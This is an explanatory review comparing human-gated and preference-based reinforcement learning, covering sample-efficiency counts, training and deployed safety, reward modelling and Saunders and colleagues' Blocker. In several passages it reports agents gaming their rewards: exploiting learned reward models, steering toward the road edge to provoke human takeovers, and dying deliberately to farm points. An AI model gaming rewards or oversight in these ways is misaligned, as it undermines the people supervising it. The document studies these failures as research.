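# Human-gated reinforcement learning compared with preference-based reinforcement learning: sample efficiency and safety

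## Two ways for a person to train an agent, and how to count their cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, give driving as an example. A good driver overtakes, yields, brakes in an emergency and negotiates with other cars, all of which is hard to put into a formula. A person can supply the judgement instead. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the person compares short recordings of the agent's behaviour, the software fits a reward to those comparisons, and the agent trains to maximise it. In human-gated reinforcement learning, the person watches the agent while it acts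 and takes the controls when it goes wrong.

Advocates of both approaches call them efficient, and advocates of human-gated reinforcement learning also call it safe, but studies use both words in different senses. A method can need little simulator time but a lot of human time, or be harmless during training but dangerous afterwards. Any comparison therefore has to begin with what each study measured.

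The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", familiar from the training of chatbots, is broader than preference-based learning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) use it to include comparisons, corrections, advice and natural language. Preference-based learning is an older, narrower category within it, though they note that many researchers use the two names interchangeably.

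### The basic terms

A *state* describes the situation in which the agent chooses an action. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Li and colleagues use, the state consists of numbers for steering, heading, speed, and distance to the road's edges, plus 240 distance readings to nearby objects. An *action* is what the agent does at one moment, which in MetaDrive is a steering angle and a push on the accelerator or brake. Each executed action counts as one environment step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually gives each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

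The *reward* is the number attached to a state and action. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task), usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives formal definitions of these terms. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which the agent never sees the true reward and works from an estimate.

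A *replay buffer* stores past steps so that the learning algorithm can reuse each one in many updates. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning, without rewards, to train the agent to reproduce the actions a person took in recorded states. Its known weakness is that small errors lead the agent into states the person never demonstrated, where it makes more errors.

### One drifting car, two schemes

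A simulated car with a half-trained policy might drift right on a long bend, cross the edge of its lane and hit a traffic cone.

Under the comparison scheme, nobody stops the car when it drifts. The software records the drive and later shows a person two segments, one with the drift and one in which the car holds its lane, and the person picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used clips of one to two seconds, and their paid raters took three to five seconds per choice on average. Raters could also call two clips equal or impossible to compare, and the software dropped the pairs they called impossible to compare.

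Each comparison is stored as a triple: the first segment, the second segment, and the verdict. The verdict doesn't show how much better the winner was, which moment spoiled the loser, or what the car should have done. The reward model has to infer that from many such triples, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns differences in score into probabilities of being preferred. Meanwhile the agent keeps practising, mostly unobserved. Christiano and colleagues' raters gave feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this independence as the practical strength of the approach, since the agent doesn't have to wait for the person, who need not be there all the time. But by the time anyone judges the drift, the car has already hit the cone, and it may hit many more before the reward model and the policy adjust.

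Under the takeover scheme, the person keeps their hands on the wheel. When the car starts to drift, they press a paddle and steer it back to the middle of the lane. For each step of the takeover, the system of Li and colleagues adds to the replay buffer the state, the action the agent proposed, the action the person took, a flag marking the intervention, and the next state. The buffer also includes the steps the agent drove unaided, so it contains a specific mistake and its correction, along with a long stretch of driving that the person watched and did not correct.

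Other takeover schemes store less data. HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) built for a driving task, stores only the states and actions recorded while the person is in control, and trains the agent to imitate those actions.

The takeover record also has a gap, because it doesn't include the collision that the person prevented. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, point out that when a person steps in early, the data come from states quite different from those the agent would reach by itself. The agent therefore gets little data from the dangerous states it will later have to handle alone.

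### Who controls the switch

An intervention can take two forms. In a *block*, the person or a stand-in vetoes the agent's action and a safe default, such as braking, replaces it. In a *takeover*, the person steers for one or more steps. A block requires less skill because the person has to recognise a bad action but not demonstrate a good one. It can still take a lot of the person's time. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a scheme that slowed the task down so that a person could stop a catastrophic action at any step, and reports that complex tasks required too much intervention.

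A scheme is *human-gated* if the person decides when control changes hands, and *agent-gated* if a learned or programmed rule determines when to call the person. Robotics papers usually call the second kind "robot-gated". *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes two such rules used together. One calls the person, and the other returns control once the agent's proposed action is close enough to the person's. Agent gating means that nobody has to watch the whole of training, as someone must under a human gate, but a bad rule can call for help at the wrong times. In a driving example from the same paper, a rule based on the agent's uncertainty failed to call for help when the car in front swerved, and later called for help on a bend that the agent could handle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes each arrangement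 as a trade-off between coverage, safety and expert effort.

Whenever a person may override the agent, the car follows neither the agent's policy nor the person's, but a mixture of the two, the *behaviour policy*. Let π be the agent's policy and π_h the person's, and let I(s,a) equal 1 if the person would reject action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues then write

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr)+\pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s)$$

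$$G(s)=\int I(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)\,da'$$

The first term covers the agent's actions that the person allows. G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the person rejects, in which case the car receives the person's own action instead. Suppose the car is near the right edge of the road and the agent would steer left with probability 0.5, go straight with 0.2 and steer right with 0.3. The person rejects only "right" and always replaces it with "left". G is then 0.3, and the car steers left with probability 0.8, goes straight with 0.2 and never turns off the road. The same formula describes a block if the safe default replaces π_h.

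Kelly and colleagues, whose algorithm introduced the term "human-gated", use a simpler gate g(s), which equals 1 whenever the person judges the state itself unsafe. The mixture becomes g(s)·π_h + (1 − g(s))·π. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) has the newest version of the formula, which allows for human irregularity by letting g be any probability between 0 and 1 and depend on the last several steps. The researchers had watched eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and found that takeovers followed a stretch without progress more than any single bad action.

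The mixture affects learning as well as safety. A Q-value estimated from its data measures how well the car drives with its guardian, and the car alone may do much worse. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their method that penalises interventions, the agent learned to drive straight at the road's edge, because a takeover raised its estimated value. It completed no routes when tested without a person. This was a single run with a human supervisor, but the mechanism follows directly from the formula.

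### Four counts of cost

A method is "sample efficient" if it needs few samples, but authors count different things as samples. Kelly and colleagues plot collisions and road departures against the number of actions the expert labelled, so steps that the agent drove unaided are not counted. Li and colleagues count every environment step. In *UBP2*, a preference-based method for robot manipulation, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the agent separate budgets for comparisons and environment steps. A simulated human answers the comparisons using the true reward, so neither budget includes a person's time. In theoretical work, *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) separates regret (the reward lost while learning), computation and the number of queries.

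Four counts measure most of what training requires in experiments with people. The number of environment steps measures simulator or robot time, and something can go wrong at each step. The number of comparisons labelled measures the rater's work, and the number of steps under human control measures the driver's work. The number of steps monitored includes both the steps under human control and those the person only watched.

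The invented figures below are for three methods that reach the same success rate. They assume four seconds per comparison (the middle of Christiano and colleagues' range) and ten environment steps per second (roughly the pace of Li and colleagues' supervisor).

| | Segment comparisons | Human-gated takeovers | Agent-gated takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 400,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
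| Comparisons labelled | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps under human control | 0 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Steps monitored | 0 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Human time | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 15 minutes |

The human-gated method needs the fewest environment steps of the three, and the comparison method needs by far the most. However, the human-gated method also takes the most human time. It would appear to take the least if its supporters reported only the steps under human control, which come to ten minutes of steering, and left out the forty minutes of watching.

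Published results can also leave out part of the person's work. In a MetaDrive experiment with a real person, Cai and colleagues gave every interactive method 10,000 environment steps. Thrifty-DAgger, which is agent-gated, ended with a success rate of 0.45, and PVP, which is human-gated, ended with 0.46. But the person steered for 3,200 steps with Thrifty-DAgger and 4,900 with PVP, and PVP also needed someone to watch all the other steps. The results table reports the steering but not the watching, although Cai and colleagues describe constant monitoring as a heavy burden.

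The number of queries can be a misleading measure of human effort. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier researchers had, but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed short clips instead of whole episodes. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists time per query as an alternative to the number of queries, and cognitive load as a direct measure of effort. Time is the closest thing to a common measure for the two approaches, but a minute of choosing between clips is probably less tiring than a minute of waiting to grab a steering wheel.

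### Training safety, deployed safety and performance

Training safety is measured by the number of harmful events while the agent learns, and deployed safety by the number it causes once trained and acting alone. Good training safety doesn't guarantee good deployed safety, because a person at the wheel who protects the car during training is absent afterwards. Final performance is how well the agent does the task, measured as a success rate or a return.

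Li and colleagues' main experiment separates the three. Their agent, trained with a human supervisor, caused about 30 safety violations (collisions with vehicles or obstacles) in 30,000 training steps. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained with a crash penalty in its reward and no supervisor, caused about 2,768 in a million steps. After training, the two performed about equally well on unseen roads. The supervised agent had a success rate of 0.83 and 0.79 violations per episode, compared with 0.82 and 0.73 for the standard agent.

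Much of that ninetyfold gap, however, comes from the supervised agent's shorter training rather than from the supervisor's protection. Per thousand environment steps, the supervised agent had about 1.0 violation and the unsupervised agent 2.8, a factor of less than three. The unsupervised agent presumably drove worst early in training, so its average somewhat understates its violation rate in that period.

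An agent can also perform well and still be unsafe when deployed. The unsupervised agent earned a higher return than the human expert, 387 against 358, but had more than four times as many violations per episode. The opposite failure is an agent that has few violations but does not complete the task. In one variant, again a single run, Li and colleagues gave their agent a flat penalty each time the person intervened. People react late, so the penalty often fell on an action that was already correct, and the agent never learned to drive. In testing it stayed where it started, with 0.42 violations per episode, compared with 0.79 for the full method, and a success rate of zero.

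Counting crashes per episode favours a car that stands still, because it has few opportunities to crash. Kelly and colleagues report collisions per metre driven, which removes this advantage, but only a success rate shows whether the car arrived. Even a successful agent can be too cautious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs learned to drive slowly and yield too often at junctions, because supervisors tend to brake when they rescue a car.

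## Learning a reward from compared segments in Atari and simulated robotics

Most current preference-based methods for games and robots build on a scheme that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The researchers tested it on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, most of which require a jointed body to walk, hop or swim. Each task has a known reward, such as the game's score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure how much the agent had learned from people's judgements alone.

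### From clips to a reward

The scheme trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, at the same time. The agent trains on the latest reward model while people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and those comparisons are used to refit the reward model. Each batch of comparisons therefore changes the agent's behaviour and the clips people see next.

A person can judge only a tiny share of the possible pairs of segments, so the software has to choose which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues train three copies of the reward model, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each copy to predict the winners, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the copies predict the same winner, the person's answer will probably add little. Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude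 approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The reward model gives each state and action a number r̂(s,a). Write R̂(σ) for the sum of these numbers over all the steps of segment σ. The Bradley-Terry model converts two such sums into the probability that the person prefers the first segment:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

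Chess ratings work similarly. The gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for the segment in which the car holds its lane and 1 for the segment in which it drifts. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

To fit the reward model, the software minimises the cross-entropy loss over the database D of comparisons:

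$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D}\Bigl[\mu(1)\ln\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu(2)\ln\hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Bigr]$$

Here μ(1) is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called a tie, and μ(2) is 1 − μ(1). The example adds −ln 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss if the person prefers the car that holds its lane, and −ln 0.12, about 2.1, if they prefer the drifting car. An expected answer therefore changes the reward model very little compared with a surprising one.

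Some unexpected answers are mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. A mistaken answer can therefore add at most 3 to the loss, whereas one on a pair with a gap of 10 would add 10 without the cap.

### Which rewards fit the same comparisons

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If every step earned 5 more, two segments of 25 steps would each gain 125, and the predicted probability would stay at 0.88. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot distinguish the original reward function from the one with 5 added, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero. The same limitation affects theoretical work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that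 a comparison gives information only about the difference between two recordings, and its algorithm guards against overestimating the best achievable return.

The missing constant doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. It matters if an episode can end early. If a crash ends the drive, adding 5 to the reward at each step favors longer drives, while subtracting 5 can make an immediate crash the best plan. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that didn't come from human feedback.

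Doubling every reward, by contrast, changes the sums to 6 and 2. The same segment still wins, but the predicted probability rises to 0.98. The scale of the reward can therefore be estimated, but only from how often people pick the lower-scoring segment. A simulated human who never makes a mistake never picks that segment, so larger multiples of the reward always fit its answers better. The best policy is the same at any scale, but without a limit on the scale, the reward model becomes overconfident.

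Comparisons can also fail to reveal whether a reward is random. A reward that is always 1 and a reward that is 0 or 2 with equal probability have the same average, so a person who compares average returns would rank all behaviour identically under both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that most uses of reinforcement learning tolerate this ambiguity because they also depend only on averages. It would matter to someone who wants to avoid a rare disaster even if doing so lowers the average return.

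### What people achieved, and what simulated humans achieved

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and gave them a short guide to each task. In the guide for the one-legged Hopper, for example, moving right was the first criterion and height was the tiebreaker. Contractors who rated Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. The contractors made 700 comparisons of 1.5-second clips for each robotics task and 5,500 comparisons of 1.7-second clips for each Atari game. The work took between 30 minutes and five hours.

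An Atari run lasted 50 million environment steps, or more than 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips, which is too long for a supervisor to reasonably watch in full. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage, so the two costs were already comparable by 2017.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their learning was less steady. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons from a simulated human did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success, which gives the agent earlier guidance.

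The Atari results were more mixed. The agent learned from a simulated human that always preferred the clip with the higher score. With 3,300 comparisons, it matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout.

Agents trained by real raters usually did about as well as those trained by the simulated human, or somewhat worse. On the robotics tasks, a real comparison was 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one. On Atari, the 5,500 real comparisons often gave results similar to those from about 3,300 simulated ones, or 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues attribute the gap to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the comparisons in a few kinds of situation. The worst case was Qbert, where the agent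 never got past the first level with real raters, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

Real raters also got better results than the simulated human on some tasks. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. Raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score. On the four-legged Ant, the instruction to prefer an upright robot had a similar effect. However, each result with real raters comes from one run, while the results for the simulated human are averages of three or five. One of the researchers also rated two of the robotics tasks. The results are good evidence that ordinary people can train such agents, but weak evidence about any single game.

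The researchers also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. They taught the Hopper to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars using about 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play. These cases are closest to the purpose of the approach, but they are the hardest to evaluate because the evidence is a video rather than a score.

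### Early clips that teach little

At the start of training the agent acts at random, and a person has to choose between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. Christiano and colleagues used a quarter of their robotics comparisons on clips of this kind, and 500 of the 5,500 on each Atari game. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the agent practise before anyone compared anything. For the first 10,000 steps it receives a reward for novelty:

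$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest to s among the states the agent has already visited. A state far from all earlier ones earns more, so the agent spreads out and produces a wider variety of movements for the person to judge.

PEBBLE's second change is to keep all past steps in a replay buffer and recalculate their rewards after each update to the reward model. Stored rewards become outdated as soon as the reward model changes, so Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from fresh steps and then discard them, which requires a great many steps. This "relabelling" let Lee and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and needs far fewer steps.

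PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks, using 1,400 comparisons per task from a simulated human. A modernised version of the 2017 method used 2,100 comparisons and fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark needed more comparisons, with limits from 2,500 to 50,000. The researchers also taught a Hopper to do a backflip by answering 50 comparisons themselves. The 2017 work used 900, but nobody has measured whether the two backflips are equally good.

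PEBBLE reduces the number of comparisons needed by first rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. This practice takes place when the agent's behavior is already at its most erratic. The agent can earn reward by falling over, which is harmless in a simulator, but a real car trained this way could earn reward by leaving the road.

Choosing useful pairs is also difficult after the first clips. Researchers had repeatedly found that choosing pairs on which copies of the reward model disagreed was little better than choosing them at random. Lee and colleagues saw a benefit on a four-legged robot but none on two simpler bodies. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. The copies disagree most about unusual situations, many of which the agent no longer encounters. A person's answers about those situations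 improve the reward model there, but not in the situations the agent is currently learning from.

In a demonstration with only eight comparisons, where a point moved across a square towards a goal, the disagreement rule mostly selected segments far from the current policy's path. The proposed remedy draws pairs at random from the agent's most recent episodes, often the last ten. It also takes half of each training batch from recent steps and cuts every compared segment into many shorter ones. Adding only the new selection rule to PEBBLE clearly improved results on three locomotion tasks.

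A short error bound supports the idea. If the reward model is wrong by ε on average in the situations the policy visits, and the estimated Q-values differ by α on average from the correct Q-values under that reward model, then the total error in the Q-values is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the estimated return. Reward errors in places the policy never goes do not appear in the bound.

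However, a better policy may lie in those places, and a bound on how accurately the agent can evaluate its current behaviour does not guarantee that it will discover anything better. Hu and colleagues reply that older segments contain high-reward behaviour only by luck, and in their locomotion tests performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole history. Their reply is fair for walking and running, where improvement is gradual, but less convincing for a task in which the agent must first find something rare by chance.

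All their comparisons came from a simulated human. With 100 comparisons on a walking task, their method averaged a return of 803, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for SAC with the true reward. On three robot-arm tasks, success rates varied so much between runs that the averages give little evidence of which method is better. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to stand, their method reached a return of 467 with 10,000 comparisons, against 503 for SAC, but only 79 with 5,000 comparisons.

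### When the agent finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model can be right about every clip that people have judged and still be wrong elsewhere. An agent that searches for high predicted reward tends to end up where the prediction is too high. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies repeated the same strokes endlessly.

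The standard remedy is for people to keep comparing segments while the agent trains, so that they soon see the odd behaviour and mark it down. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when they trained without new comparisons. Adding demonstrations, which are recordings of a person playing, usually helped a lot, especially in games that require much exploration. Agents can exploit hand-written rewards too. Lee and colleagues' simulated Walker earned the maximum score on the official reward by moving on one leg, and 200 human comparisons taught it to use both.

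Collecting comparisons throughout training is a good defence against lasting faults in the learned reward, but it corrects a mistake only after the agent has exploited it and someone has noticed. It also requires raters to stay available throughout. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the learned reward's mistakes when comparisons are few.

Their first measure deals with overconfidence. If a segment wins its comparison, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the two sums grows, so fitting never reaches a natural stopping point. The cap that Christiano and colleagues used limits the damage from one wrong answer but does not remove this tendency. Bai and colleagues soften the verdict: the winner counts as preferred with probability 1 − ε and the loser with probability ε. The loss is then smallest at a finite gap,

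$$\hat R(\sigma^{\text{win}})-\hat R(\sigma^{\text{lose}})=\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Tasks with few comparisons did best with a larger ε, as one would expect if overfitting is worst there.

The second measure addresses overestimated Q-values. Ordinary Q-learning also estimates the value of actions the agent has never tried, and the policy shifts toward actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Bai and colleagues train a second, conservative Q-function using only actions in the replay buffer, and penalise the policy for deviating from the actions to which that function assigns high values. On a running task, the earlier label-saving methods SURF and MRN overestimated values by 32% and 25%, while STAR overestimated them by 7%.

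Across six tasks, with 100 to 4,000 comparisons from a simulated human, STAR averaged 94% of SAC's score, compared with 70% for MRN and 53% for PEBBLE. Both measures contributed, and without them the success rate at opening a window dropped from 65% to 10%. Bai and colleagues also used 50 human comparisons for each of four new movements, including another Hopper backflip. The evidence for these movements is again video, and every experiment took place in simulation.

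### Letting a machine answer the easy comparisons

Another way to reduce human labeling is to have a model judge some of the comparisons. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, present ROVED, which uses a model trained on pictures and captions. The model scores how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door", and the method picks the segment with the higher total score. These judgments are fast but unreliable, and agents trained on such scores alone had no meaningful success.

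ROVED therefore checks each verdict against the current reward model. It keeps the verdict if the two roughly agree and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below about one in a thousand. It sends the doubtful cases in between to an "oracle", a more trustworthy judge, within a fixed budget, and also uses the oracle's answers to improve the image model. Reversing verdicts is risky because a confidently wrong reward model would cause a correct verdict to be reversed and then train on that mistake.

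On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers. When the image model had already learned a related task, 2,500 answers were as effective as 25,000. But Ghosh and colleagues report no trial with human raters, and in one set of tests the oracle was a large AI model. They compare ROVED with PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, but not with the stronger methods of Hu and colleagues or Bai and colleagues.

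| Study | Task | Comparisons | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robotics tasks | 700 each | Contractors, one author | Close to training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | From failure on Qbert to better than the true score on Enduro |
| Lee and colleagues | Three locomotion tasks | 1,400 each | Simulated human | Equal to SAC |
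| Hu and colleagues | Walking | 100 | Simulated human | 85% of SAC's return |
| Bai and colleagues | Running | 100 | Simulated human | 96% of the best performance |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Robot arm, after a related task | 2,500 | No human raters reported | Equal to PEBBLE with 25,000 |

The number of comparisons has fallen by more than the amount of behaviour compared. For the task of opening a drawer, Lee and colleagues allowed 25,000 or 50,000 comparisons of 10-step segments, while Hu and colleagues allowed 3,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. With two segments per comparison, Lee's smaller budget covered 500,000 steps of behaviour and Hu's covered 300,000. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that longer segments help more per comparison but less per frame.

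The lowest comparison counts with reported scores also come from simulated humans, which never tire or misread a clip. If the 2017 ratio still holds, a real person would need up to twice as many comparisons for the same result. None of these studies tested this at 100 comparisons, where a few mistakes would make up a much larger share of the data.

None of these studies counts falls, collisions or other harm during training. A simulated fall damages nothing, and the method even depends on falls, because people can only rate behaviour as worse if they see it in a clip. One way to avoid falls during training is to have people compare imagined or previously recorded behaviour.

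### How many comparisons are enough in theory

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin construct an interface that turns a person's comparisons into the rewards an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm expects. They prove that the algorithm then needs no more environment steps than it would with a reward signal, and that the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of steps.

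A toy case, much simpler than theirs, shows why this is plausible. Suppose the true reward is one of 1,000 candidates, and each comparison rules out half of those that remain. Ten comparisons identify it, no matter how many steps the agent then trains for. Now suppose the person errs 12% of the time, as in the example with sums of 3 and 1. Asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer requires 90 comparisons, and the chance that at least one of the ten majority answers is wrong is about 2%.

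The theorem assumes that the person's choices follow a probabilistic model based on an underlying reward, such as Bradley-Terry. Wang, Liu and Jin treat preferences without such a reward separately. The toy calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but real raters' errors may not be. If a clip of Qbert confuses everyone, collecting nine answers is no more reliable than collecting one. The calculation further assumes that some pair of clips will always halve the remaining candidates, but such a pair may not exist. For example, if the agent has never overtaken a car, there are no clips of overtaking to compare.

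## A person who blocks catastrophic actions in Atari

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used three Atari games to test whether an agent could learn without a single catastrophe if a person watched every action and blocked the dangerous ones. The agent still learned from the game's score, so the person had to convey only what the agent must never do, whereas Christiano and colleagues' raters had to convey the task itself.

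### From a human guard to a trained one

At each step, the person sees the current screen and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it is catastrophic. When the person blocks an action, the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. Saunders and colleagues let the person decide which actions are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under all circumstances, even in the first minute of training. For a car learning to drive, for example, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic but driving too slowly would not.

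Nobody can check every action by hand for the millions of frames an Atari agent needs. The software saves each state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it, then uses these records to train a classifier called the Blocker. Once the Blocker predicts the person's decisions well on records it wasn't trained on, it permanently replaces the person.

The Blocker is meant to prevent catastrophes, so missing one is worse than blocking a safe action, which only slows learning. It scores each action from 0 to 1, so the researchers could start with a very low threshold for blocking and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

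Two of the researchers provided the human oversight, which lasted about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that a person could keep up. The Blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

### Results in the three games

Researchers normally let Atari agents die millions of times, so Saunders and colleagues had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Without oversight | With the person, then the Blocker |
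|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on Level 1 | Agent had to choose again | Over 10,000 catastrophes; one death per 200 frames | One death per 10,000 frames |

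Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, although it could have, because the same action no longer always has the same effect. They compared the blocked agent with one that could take catastrophic actions but received a large penalty for each. The blocked agent improved faster and scored much better overall. In Road Runner, though, the penalties themselves appear to have lowered the other agent's average score, so the gap probably overstates how much better the blocked agent played.

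The human work also went beyond the 4.5 hours. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to early penalties by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, so the person never saw it try to shoot the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours. Instead, they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a simulator. They also cleaned the labels for Space Invaders and Road Runner by hand.

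The human labour spent on one agent can also protect others. The Pong Blocker, trained while one agent played, stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and a different learning algorithm. It even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why a penalised agent repeats its mistakes

The agent that was free to cause catastrophes learned to avoid most of them, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games. In principle, it should have become safe after a few catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no later gain could make up for it.

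For Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while learning something else. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains no penalties for going there. Because the network uses the same weights for every situation, updates that improve its play elsewhere can also change what it does near the bottom. Eventually the agent goes back, receives the penalty and learns to avoid the area again.

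Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described this cycle, which occurs even on toy problems. They trained a separate model to predict imminent catastrophe and lowered the agent's reward as the predicted danger rose, which discourages dangerous actions but cannot block them.

To test the explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe in Pong. While it continued to learn, it made 0.012 attempts per episode, or about one every 80 episodes. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, but unlucky draws alone don't explain these attempts, because the rate rose to 0.079 when it always took its most probable action. Freezing the weights cut the rate to 0.003 with random draws and to zero without them. Even after the agent had mastered the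 game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

The agent still attempted catastrophic actions, even though the Blocker had been stopping and penalising them throughout training. Blocking therefore made training safe without making the agent safe, so the Blocker has to stay for as long as the agent keeps learning. A frozen Pong agent that always takes its most probable action may be safe to deploy without the Blocker, but Saunders and colleagues report no test of this for the other two games.

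Preference-based learning has the same weakness. The penalty only lowered the reward for a catastrophe, and a reward model fitted to comparisons can do the same. An agent that forgets will return to the catastrophe even if the reward model is perfect. A replay buffer might help by letting the agent keep training on old penalties. The Space Invaders agent had one and its catastrophes still persisted, but the software limited every reward in that game to between -1 and 1, so the penalty may have been too small.

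### The deaths the Blocker missed

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. Agents often learn to repeat part of Level 1 by dying at the right moment, because they score more there than they can on Level 2. The agent therefore gains points by dying, which the Blocker has to prevent.

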